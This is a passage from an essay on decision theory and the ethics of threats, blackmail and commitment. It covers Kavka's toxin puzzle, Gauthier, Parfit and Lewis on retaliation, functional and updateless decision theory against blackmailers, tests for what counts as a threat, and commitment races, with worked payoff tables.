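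The philosopher Gregory Kavka discussed this problem in the context of nuclear war in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), then reduced it to a simple offer in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, the money will reach her account by ten in the morning, and after that she is free to change her mind. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

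She would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for $1 million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. She knows this at midnight, so Kavka thinks she can't intend to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He compares intentions to beliefs. People can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them, since their evidence limits what they can believe. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend in the same way.

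The difficulty in the bet arises because all the benefit comes from forming the intention, and acting on it only harms the agent. An adversary, a conditional threat or harm to others can't explain the difficulty, because the bet involves none of them.

Retaliation raises three separate questions: whether it is rational to acquire the disposition to retaliate, whether it is rational to act on that disposition after an attack, and whether either would be moral. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second.

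### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliating could be rational even when it gained nothing. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning. Gauthier agreed that the intention to retaliate was rational and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so he concluded that retaliating must be rational too. On this view, an agent should choose the plan that serves its ends best and then follow it, unless something happens that the plan didn't allow for. The state in the example knew that its threat had a 1% chance of failing, so an attack is no reason to abandon the plan.

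This looks like wishful thinking, since a claim isn't true just because it would be useful if it were. MacIntosh considers the reply, on Gauthier's behalf, that rationality, unlike truth, might depend on people's purposes, if a rational act is just one that belongs to the most useful way of making decisions.

Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, raised an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose it is rational to act on whichever disposition is best to have. Before the attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, but afterwards it leaves the state 20 worse off and deters nobody. A state that acts on the best disposition should therefore drop it. Gauthier replied that this counts the risk of failure twice, because the state had already allowed for that risk when it made the plan. But at that point the state weighed the risk against a good chance of deterring the attack, and that chance has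 gone.

MacIntosh accepts Vorobej's objection and tries to solve the problem by changing the agent's preferences. A state that wants only to minimise harm would do better if it came to want revenge, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. David Lewis had already considered a similar idea in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He thought it achieved little, because satisfying a desire that clashes with everything else the agent cares about is rational only in a minimal sense.

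### Why a failed threat differs from a kept promise

Gauthier later withdrew part of his defence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares a promise with a threat between neighbouring farmers. In the first case, a farmer's crops will be ready a week before her neighbour's, and both do better if they help each other. She wants to promise to return his help, but she is selling her farm and retiring to Florida after the harvest, so she would lose nothing by breaking her word. In the second case, they share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The neighbour plans to stop contributing because he expects her to maintain the lane anyway. She threatens to let it go to ruin, although she would suffer too.

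The table gives illustrative payoffs for the farmer at the point when she has to decide whether to keep her word.

| | If she had never committed herself | If she keeps her word | If she goes back on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised to return his help, and he has helped | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| She threatened to abandon the lane, and he has stopped contributing anyway | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If she considers only the consequences from now on, she should go back on her word in both cases. On Gauthier's 1984 view, she should keep it in both. His 1994 test is whether keeping the commitment leaves her better off than if she had never made one. The promise passes this test because 8 is more than 5, but the threat doesn't because 2 is less than 5.

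The difference arises because a promise has to be kept after it has worked, whereas a threat has to be carried out after it has failed. When the farmer has to return her neighbour's help, she already has what she wanted from her plan, but when she has to abandon the lane, she has learned that making the threat was a mistake, even if a reasonable one. Gauthier had previously treated the failure as something the plan already covered. He now thought that an agent who ignored it would be disregarding what she knew about how her plan had turned out.

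If carrying out a failed threat is irrational, a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. Perfectly rational people who could read each other's intentions could then trust each other's promises but not deter each other. Gauthier would still drink the toxin, because being ill for a day and having $1 million is better than staying well without the money.

The new test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if nobody helps her. If she gets help and returns it, she has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. That averages 6.4, so an unconditional promise to return the help looks worth making. But she will know which outcome she faces before she has to return the help, and if it is the bad one, the test allows her to break her promise. Her neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help and nothing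 if she doesn't, so helping her would get him 8 on average. He stays at home instead, which gets him 9, and both do worse than if she could have bound herself.

Gauthier can still defend carrying out some failed threats by applying the test to whole policies. Suppose the farmer has ten disputes like the one over the lane. Nine threats work, and each leaves her 5 better off. The tenth fails, and carrying it out leaves her 3 worse off. She is still 42 better off than if she had no policy of making threats, so carrying out the tenth is rational. Gauthier's own example is a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. But such a policy can't include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed, because a single failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. All-out nuclear retaliation is an obvious candidate,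 so applying the test to policies gives up much of what Gauthier originally defended.

The same test applies to a policy of refusing ransoms. The earlier calculation for a target building a reputation compared the loss from refusing only with the future demands that refusing would prevent. Gauthier also counts the demands that the policy has already prevented.

### Bombs, coconuts and an armed robbery

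It is hard to see why a disposition's past benefits should justify acting on it now. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and this once saves his life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would do the victim almost no harm and he would soon be free. If past benefits justify acting on a disposition, he should refuse and die. Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong, because those benefits give the victim no reason to die now.

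Gauthier could say instead that a disposition has to be worth having at the moment of acting. The man could then hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that this would undermine the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while she is seeking her neighbour's help. Once she has it, if she has no further deals to make, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break her word.

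Parfit takes another case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug is rational. But under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier objected that this behaviour was useful, since it convinced the robber that threats would not work. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version the crazy acts only do harm, although they come from a disposition it was rational to acquire.

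This is a strong objection to the general principle that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions. It is weaker against a narrower principle that covers only the act the other side expected. Burning the manuscripts plays no part in driving the robber away, whereas an adversary holds back because it expects retaliation. Gauthier could perhaps defend retaliation on that basis without defending burning the manuscripts, but he would still have to explain why the expectation matters once it has failed to deter.

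Lewis reaches much the same conclusion as Parfit with a shorter argument. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second, even though the first may cause the second.

Lewis and Parfit still need to explain how a rational agent could acquire the disposition to retaliate while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it. Parfit answers that people may need indirect means, such as drugs or hypnosis. He allows that believing Gauthier's theory might also help, because someone who thought retaliation rational could simply decide on it. But that would show only that the belief was useful. A threatener might have good reason to take a pill that made him believe the theory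 even if it were false.

Lewis and Parfit seem to have the stronger argument about a single failed threat, especially since Gauthier came to agree that carrying one out is normally irrational. If they are right, though, being known to be rational can be a serious handicap.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen described another way to keep to a plan, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). As Andreou describes it, a resolute agent is willing to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. She still makes a decision and could decide otherwise, unlike a bound agent, which Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* as an automaton that carries out its earlier plan without deciding anything.

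One argument for resoluteness is that it can be reasonable not to reopen a question one has already settled. MacIntosh rejects this argument in the nuclear case, because thinking again after an attack would prevent a great deal of pointless harm. Another argument, close to Gauthier's, is that people who can stick to their plans do better overall. This is true of somebody saving for retirement, who may prefer to spend a little on each payday but will be worse off by her own standards if she gives in every time. The farmer who keeps her promise also ends up better off. But an agent whose threat has failed does not, because the benefit that was supposed to justify the plan never arrived.

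Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, they may need commitment devices only to make up for a lack of resolve. This seems plausible for saving and promising, but for threats it assumes that retaliating can be rational even when it would achieve nothing, which is the point in dispute. Under functional and updateless decision theory, agents should also follow the policy that does best overall, but the justification rests on changing how agents should evaluate their choices.

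### Whether it is moral

Whether it is moral to carry out the threat is a separate question, because an act can serve the agent's ends and still be wrong. Kavka's 1978 paper considers a defender who probably has no way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack except by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

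Philosophers have generally assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka finds this assumption in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, and Anthony Kenny used it to condemn nuclear deterrence. The assumption makes sense for most intentions, which matter mainly because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention is unusual because it works by influencing someone else, and if it succeeds the agent never performs the act. Kavka therefore thinks forming such an intention can be right when enough lives depend on it.

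But a good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Someone who sees that killing innocent people would be wrong can't sincerely plan to do it without becoming a worse person, for example by coming to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, and wrong for someone to reform if he is already corrupt enough to retaliate.

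Lewis accepts that one person could be both a benefactor of his country and ready to commit a massacre, and sees no need for a single verdict on him. But he thinks the case has little to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander wouldn't know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. He could therefore intend to retaliate only if it might do some good. Lewis argues that with an arsenal as large as America's, that prospect is frightening enough to deter. This is a good answer for a nuclear power with a large arsenal, but it helps much less with extortion, where a target often knows that refusing will leave it worse off than paying.

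More ordinary threats raise the moral question too. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, considers police officers who order a fleeing suspect to stop or be shot. Making the threat may be acceptable, but killing someone to stop him running away is excessive, since the law presumes him innocent. Shooting him might deter other suspects, but then the police would be using him as an example. They can't rely on bluffing either, because the public would notice that they never fired. Finkelstein looks for a justification in Gauthier's account of promises, but concedes that this won't persuade anyone who rejects that account.

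### What a device settles and what it doesn't

A commitment device avoids the puzzle because nobody has to choose to retaliate after the attack. Leaving aside false alarms, the state in the opening example could install an automatic system and compare an expected loss of 1.2 with one of 50. In a note on Gauthier's 1984 paper, the game theorists Brams and Kilgour say that his calculation makes sense only if precommitments guarantee that the threats will be carried out.

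Some philosophers have tried to use automatic retaliation devices to justify retaliation by agents that don't have them. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn argued that if it is legitimate to threaten somebody, it is also legitimate to program a machine to carry out the threat, and therefore to carry it out by hand. Alexander accepted that this would let a town set up an automatic machine gun to shoot trespassers on the courthouse lawn, if it gave them enough warning. Finkelstein objects to the last step of the argument. Whoever sets up the machine chooses once, before the offence, and can justify that choice by the offences it will prevent, whereas someone who retaliates by hand has to make a separate choice when there is no longer anything to prevent.

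Gauthier makes a similar argument about the toxin. He imagines spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into one's mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, the money would be worth the discomfort. Simply deciding to drink would earn the same money without the discomfort, so Gauthier thinks that must be rational too. But the person on the couch can't refuse the toxin in the morning, whereas someone who has only decided to drink it already has the money by then and still needs a reason to drink.

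## Do some decision theories make an agent immune to threats?

Someone who has merely decided to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle, or to retaliate, still needs a reason to do so once the act can no longer do any good. Functional and updateless decision theory are attempts to supply that reason. If they succeed, a rational agent could refuse to pay a blackmailer without first binding itself to refuse, and blackmailers who foresaw the refusal would not threaten it.

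### Four answers to one blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it, so he can't call her bluff. She is very good at predicting what he will do, and she starts the program only if she expects him to pay. He has just received her letter.

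A causal decision theorist chooses the act with the best effects, given how things stand. Because the program is already running, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays.

An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that he would be happiest to learn he had chosen. Once the letter has come, he would be much happier to learn that he had paid than that he had refused, so he also pays.

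A functional decision theorist starts from the fact that the blackmailer has already predicted what he will do. He treats his decision and her prediction as two results of one procedure, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer wherever they are. He then looks for the result that would be best in both places. If the procedure leads to paying, she will have foreseen it and started the program, and he loses $1,000. If it leads to refusing, she will almost certainly have left him alone. He therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

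An updateless decision theorist chooses a policy, a rule for how to respond to anything he might observe. He follows the policy that would do best on average according to his prior, the beliefs he held before the letter arrived. Here the best policy is to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves prefer a version of functional decision theory that chooses policies, and they think the difference matters only when several agents interact.

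Neither theory amounts to a rule of never paying. Suppose the blackmailer always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A policy of paying loses $1,000, and a policy of refusing loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if

*e* < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing loses $900 on average. At 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100, and a functional decision theorist would pay. (The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip.) The same condition applies to a target that commits to refusing ransoms, whose chance of being threatened has to be below the demand divided by the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares add the claim that an agent should still act on this calculation after the threat has arrived.

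Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who pays such letters loses $10,990 on average, while one who refuses loses $10,000. The sender can't harm her, so this is closer to a confidence trick than to extortion.

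| Decision theory | What the agent looks for | Blackmail program | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The act with the best effects from now on | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential | The act that would be the best news | Pays | Pays |
| Functional | The best result of the procedure that the predictor has modelled | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless | The policy that does best according to the prior | Refuses | Refuses |

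### The same protection by binding oneself early

A causal decision theorist who foresees the blackmail can protect himself equally well. If he binds himself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction, he changes what she will predict. With her error rate at 0.09%, this lowers his expected loss from $1,000 to $900, so he should be willing to spend up to $100 on a commitment device. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that he would pay for one, and they count it as an advantage of their theory that a functional decision theorist doesn't have to.

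The remaining difference is timing. If the blackmailer studied a causal decision theorist yesterday, nothing he does today can change her prediction, so he has no causal reason to bind himself against her. He also can't bind himself against a kind of blackmail he hasn't thought of, unless he commits to doing whatever he would have wanted to commit to. A functional decision theorist is protected in both cases. However, a blackmailer may find it easier to verify a commitment device than a way of thinking, and anyone can claim to follow functional decision theory.

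### The person holding the letter

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018), he imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable predictor but can make mistakes, and you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You might well have avoided blackmail if you had been the kind of person who refuses, but you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

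Defenders reply that refusers do better on average. Suppose a million people would pay the blackmailer with the program, a million would refuse, and her error rate is 0.09%. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. She mistakenly blackmails 900 of the refusers, who lose $1 million each, or $900 million in total. The refusers are $100 better off on average, but each of the 900 is $999,000 worse off than if they had paid. Schwarz accepts that selfish refusers often do better on average. He would rather judge a theory by how well its followers do in the situations they actually face, however those situations came about, though he admits that he can't prove this is the right standard.

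Another reply, from a commenter on Schwarz's essay, is that the letter's recipient may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination as she works out what the real target would do. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. Refusing saves the real target $1,000 if the recipient is imaginary but loses $999,000 if he is real, so even someone less sure than Schwarz would have a causal reason to refuse only if he were more than 99.9% confident that he was imaginary.

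Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory changes the question. Causal decision theorists consider what would happen if they refused, whereas functional decision theorists consider what would happen if their theory recommended refusing. The answer to that second question is mostly about situations in which no letter arrives, so there is nothing to refuse. Functional decision theorists also have to suppose that a mathematical procedure gives a different result from its actual one, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody has a good account of what would follow from that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a closely related problem, how to work out what depends on a decision procedure, is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

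Schwarz thinks a simpler way to make an agent resist blackmail is to give it some pride. A causal decision theorist who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. His pride works much like the anger that made threats credible in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model. In the case of the program, he would have to value defiance at more than $999,000. But pride is a cruder protection than a policy, because a proud agent would also refuse a blackmailer whose predictions were too poor to make refusing worthwhile.

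### A bomb in the box

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019). He thinks any plausible decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. By this principle the target with the letter should pay, but a functional decision theorist refuses.

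MacAskill illustrates the point with an example in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Nobody else is left in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation. A functional decision theorist takes the left box, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen that policy and left out the bomb, saving you $100. By this reasoning, you should pay the $100 only if you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

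Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, accepts this conclusion. He thinks anyone who describes such a problem should have in mind some process that puts people into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the situations that process might produce. Another reader pointed out that the answer depends on exactly what the predictor predicted. If she predicted what you would do on seeing an empty left box, you would obviously take it, so the bomb must be there by mistake, and an updateless agent would then pay the $100. Likewise, refusing blackmail protects the target only if the blackmailer has predicted how the target would respond to this particular letter.

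MacAskill thinks the two sides disagree because they are evaluating different things. Causal decision theory evaluates acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe the best way of making decisions over a lifetime. He suggests applying causal decision theory to both acts and ways of making decisions. It may then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail but still wrong to refuse when blackmailed. This is close to what Parfit and Lewis thought about retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among their predecessors, but their view is closer to the one he gave up. By his test in that paper, a single refusal that failed to prevent blackmail would be irrational, because it would leave the target worse off than if they had never adopted the policy of refusing.

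The two sides disagree even about what the person holding the letter would lose by refusing. Schwarz and MacAskill say refusing leaves him far worse off than paying, while Yudkowsky and Soares say he should compare paying with never having received the letter. Both sides accept that being known in advance as someone who refuses is better if blackmailers take that into account. No theory of rational choice can settle whether they do, because that depends on the blackmailers.

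### When blackmailers threaten refusers anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that their blackmailer starts the program only if she expects to be paid. But she could commit to starting it whatever she predicts. The table lists both sides' payoffs in dollars, with the target's first.

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **She threatens only people she expects to pay** | −1,000, +1,000 | 0, 0 |
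| **She threatens him whatever she expects** | −1,000, +1,000 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |

If a blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, her target should refuse. If she threatens him regardless, refusing doesn't prevent the threat, so even a functional decision theorist should pay. Both arrangements are stable, because a selective blackmailer does best to leave a refuser alone, and an unconditional one who meets a payer has no reason to change. The outcome depends on which side's policy responds to the other's, and a blackmailer can follow functional decision theory as easily as her target can. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its policy first, which can turn into a race to commit.

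Some writers on AI expect that sufficiently intelligent agents would use reasoning to avoid such conflicts. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, agrees that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict but considers several usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. The table gives his caution some support, since two perfectly rational agents could end up in either stable arrangement, or in the bottom-right cell if each expected the other to yield.

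A more ordinary problem is that the blackmailer may predict poorly. In the example, the harm is a thousand times the demand, so refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer correctly predicts refusals more than 99.9% of the time. Decision theory, like a commitment to refuse ransoms, protects least against small demands backed by enormous harms.

How the prediction is made also matters. MacAskill notes that someone could predict fairly well from nationality alone if Scots tended to choose one way and the English another. Such a prediction doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so on the most natural reading a functional decision theorist would treat its accuracy as a coincidence and choose as a causal decision theorist would. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend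 on the same procedure. Real extortionists rarely fit that assumption. If a ransomware gang expects hospitals to pay because other hospitals have paid, a hospital that follows functional decision theory has no special reason to refuse.

Gangs that threaten everybody don't predict who will refuse, so a lone refuser gains nothing. Functional decision theory could still help if many targets reasoned in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten spend $1,000 each to vote. Causal decision theorists vote only if they already expect the others to, whereas functional decision theorists vote because they know the others are reasoning as they are. Refusing ransoms could work similarly. In the earlier example, a gang stops threatening 100 targets once 76 of them refuse. If 80 targets share a decision procedure that leads them to refuse, the threats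 stop and nobody loses anything. If only 70 share it and the rest pay, refusing wouldn't stop the threats and each refuser would lose 100, so the procedure should lead them to pay. Copies of one computer program might reason alike enough for this to work, but hospitals and families probably don't.

### When an updateless agent should give in

An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior beliefs, so some priors can lead it to pay blackmailers. Suppose paying costs $1,000 and a carried-out threat costs $1,000,000. The agent believes that 1% of blackmailers will threaten it whatever its policy is, and that the rest will threaten it only if they predict, without error, that it will pay. It can't tell the two kinds apart. Refusing then loses $10,000 per blackmailer on average, while paying loses $1,000. The agent should therefore pay every blackmailer, even though 99% of them would not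 have threatened it if its policy were to refuse.

If the agent can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, it might pay only the unconditional ones. But that gives other blackmailers a reason to become unconditional, so the agent also has to estimate how many would. Suppose it expects half of all blackmailers to bind themselves if it pays those who do. Paying them would lose $500 on average. If only one blackmailer in 10,000 would be unconditional without that encouragement, refusing them all would lose $100 on average, so the agent should refuse. If the figure were one in 1,000, refusing would lose $1,000, so it should pay. These estimates are guesses about how strangers would respond to a policy, and a small change in them can change whether the agent should pay.

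MacAskill worries that judging choices by a prior means ignoring what one has learned since. If you used to prefer avocado sandwiches but now know you like hummus better, you should choose hummus. Demski replies that an updateless agent would do so, because even by its prior the best policy is to eat whatever it turns out to like. The agent ignores new information only when its prior implies that using it would do harm, for example by attracting blackmail. This answers the sandwich objection, but an agent whose prior was wrong about blackmailers might keep to a bad policy long after the evidence counted against it.

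### What counts as a threat?

People often sum up this approach as "refuse threats, accept offers", which is only useful to an agent that can tell the two apart. A tenant who refused to pay rent because he considered the prospect of eviction blackmail would soon be evicted. The usual distinction is that extortion leaves the target worse off than the default, while a trade leaves them better off. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a short essay on a rationality forum, asks why the default should matter, since it is no longer available once someone has made a demand. The essay suggests that calling something blackmail may only express our feeling that we shouldn't cooperate, without explaining why.

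One possible baseline is what would have happened if the two parties had never dealt with each other. By this test, a gang that demands protection money is making a threat, and a baker who won't hand over bread without payment is making an offer.

By this test, a bystander who will save a drowning child only if you pay him $1,000 is making an offer, because the child would have drowned without him. But most people would call it extortion, because he should save the child anyway. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick used a baseline that can explain this reaction. He compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" covers both what people predict and what morality requires. He recognised that the two can differ. If a slave owner beats a slave every day and proposes to stop in return for some service, the proposal improves on what the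 slave can predict but not on what he is owed. Nozick suggested that in such cases we might use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

A third test is whether the threatener arranged the harm to influence the target. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed asking what the other side would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. A bystander who would then save the child is extorting you, while one who would walk on is offering a trade, however callous. A landlord's threat to evict isn't extortion by this test, because he would still evict a tenant who couldn't be influenced and let the flat to somebody else.

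An extortionist could try to pass this test by learning to enjoy the harm, so that he would inflict it anyway. But if he changed himself because he expected people to give in, the harm is still meant to influence them, so the test has to cover earlier decisions as well as the present one. Another commenter objected that it is hard to define an agent that can't respond to incentives, because the agent would have to do something, and the other side's behaviour might depend on what it does.

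| Case | Worse than never dealing with each other? | Worse than normal conduct? | Harm arranged to influence the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters strike for higher pay | No | Depends on what each side owes the other | Yes, if they would otherwise keep working |
| Lawsuit that the claimant expects to profit from | Yes | No, if the claim is honest | No |
| Lawsuit that would cost more than it could win | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
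| Reward-based extortion | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Under the no-dealings test, the firefighters are offering their labour at a higher price, because the city would have no fire service if they had never worked for it. By the standard of normal conduct, each side can accuse the other of endangering the public, because the firefighters are expected to turn up and the city is expected to pay fairly. Under the influence test, the strike is a threat if the firefighters would rather work at the old wage than not work at all, because they are then striking only to influence the city. But the city may be doing the same thing when it refuses a rise that it would rather pay than lose its fire service. Almost all bargaining involves holding out against a deal that one would accept if necessary. An agent that refused to give way to this could never settle a strike, and the rule "refuse threats" does not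 help it decide what wage to accept.

Lawsuits show the difference between the tests more clearly. Suppose suing costs 20 and the claimant expects to win 100. She would sue whether or not the defendant responds to pressure, so her demand for a settlement is a warning in Schelling's sense, even though the defendant would be better off had they never met. If she expects to win only 10, she would lose money in court, so she threatens to sue only because she hopes for a settlement. A defendant known to refuse such settlements can expect fewer of these demands. Schelling's insurance company, which sues over a dented car to protect its reputation, is harder to classify. It would lose money suing this driver but gain by influencing others, so it would sue even if he couldn't be influenced, and his refusal to settle wouldn't prevent the lawsuit.

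The reward-based scheme that Ramírez and colleagues analyse is a good test case for definitions of a threat because the extortionist never proposes to hurt anyone directly. In the earlier example, an outsider binds itself to pay a supplier for withholding parts unless the factory pays a fee. This adds a new move before the factory's ordinary dealings with the supplier, in which the factory accepts or declines. Ramírez and colleagues call the scheme non-coercive because it uses a reward. The supplier does gain if the factory declines, but the factory is worse off either way than if the outsider had stayed away, so for the factory the scheme is a threat by the no-dealings test. It is also a threat by the influence test, because the outsider wants the supplier to withhold parts only to put pressure on the factory. The result is less definite by the standard of normal conduct, since firms often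 pay suppliers for exclusive deals. The extortionist can also be one of the original players, which makes the scheme harder to distinguish from ordinary competition.

The influence test is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to refuse, because refusing can prevent a harm only if the other side's plans depend on whether the target will give in. An agent that could estimate this dependence could compare how it would fare under each policy, without having to decide what counts as a threat. But making that estimate requires knowing the other side's motives, which an extortionist has a reason to disguise. For example, the outsider can pose as a rival buyer who wants the supplier for itself, and a claimant with a worthless case can insist that she expects to win.

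## What happens when both sides can commit?

If a threatener and its target can both commit, the result depends on which of them learns of the other's commitment while it can still change course. The table uses the earlier ransom example, with a demand of 30, a harm of 100 to the target and a cost of 10 to the threatener.

| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener learns in time that the target can't pay | 0 | 0 |
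| The target learns in time that the threatener can't back down | −30 | +30 |
| Both bind themselves before learning about the other | −100 | −10 |

The date of a commitment matters less than when the other side hears of it. If the threatener binds itself on Monday and the target binds itself on Tuesday without having heard, the threatener gains nothing from committing first and has to inflict the harm.

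Both sides can have good reasons to take this risk. Suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has already bound itself, and that if it waits, the other soon will. The target will have to pay 30 if it waits, but loses only 20 on average if it binds itself now. The threatener gets nothing if it waits, but gains 22 on average if it binds itself now. So both bind themselves, and the target suffers the harm. As before, binding is the better choice for the target when it puts the chance that the other is already bound below 30%, and for the threatener when it puts that chance below 75%, so both can find the gamble worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

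### When the order is known

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, analyze games in which players make unbreakable commitments in a known order. They call a set of best commitments an "extortion", even if it involves no extortion in the ordinary sense. One of their games has the following payoffs, with Row's listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
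|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Column does better with left whatever Row does, so without commitments Row plays top and both get 2. If Column first commits to playing right when Row plays top and left when he plays bottom, Row gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Column gets 3. Playing right after he plays top would lower her payoff by 2, so he would have no reason to believe the threat if she weren't bound.

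If Row commits first, he can bind himself to top. Column then gains nothing by playing right, and both get 2 again. If each makes the same commitment without learning of the other's, Row plays top, Column plays right, and both get nothing.

Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts in a two-player game if commitments can depend on what the other player does. Suppose Column would get some outcome by committing second. If she commits first instead, she can promise Row that outcome if he plays his part in it and threaten him with something no better if he does anything else. Such a threat must exist, because otherwise Row would have a move that guaranteed him more whatever she did, and he would have committed to it when he went first.

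The result depends on the commitment being conditional. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, but one who commits to playing whatever beats the opponent's move always wins. The result also fails with three players. In one example, two allies get 2 each if the one with leverage over the third player commits first. They get only 1 each if the other ally commits first and the third player second, because the third player has then committed before the ally with leverage does.

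Harrenstein and colleagues prove that when players commit in a known order, every game has a set of best conditional commitments whose outcome nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. But they take the order as given, and in a two-player dispute each side has a reason to try to commit first.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. It therefore gains by committing early. Learning that someone else has already committed can hurt it, because it will adapt to that commitment.

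Each agent does better by committing before the others, so it has a reason to commit while it is still ignorant. This leaves them all worse off than if everyone had first learned more about the world and each other. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh the value of further thought against the risk of being late, and to commit too soon.

He uses "first" to mean first in what the agents have learned, as in the Monday and Tuesday example. A prediction can have the same effect as an announcement. If an agent works out what another will commit to, it may give in before the other has done anything, so even thinking about an opponent can be risky.

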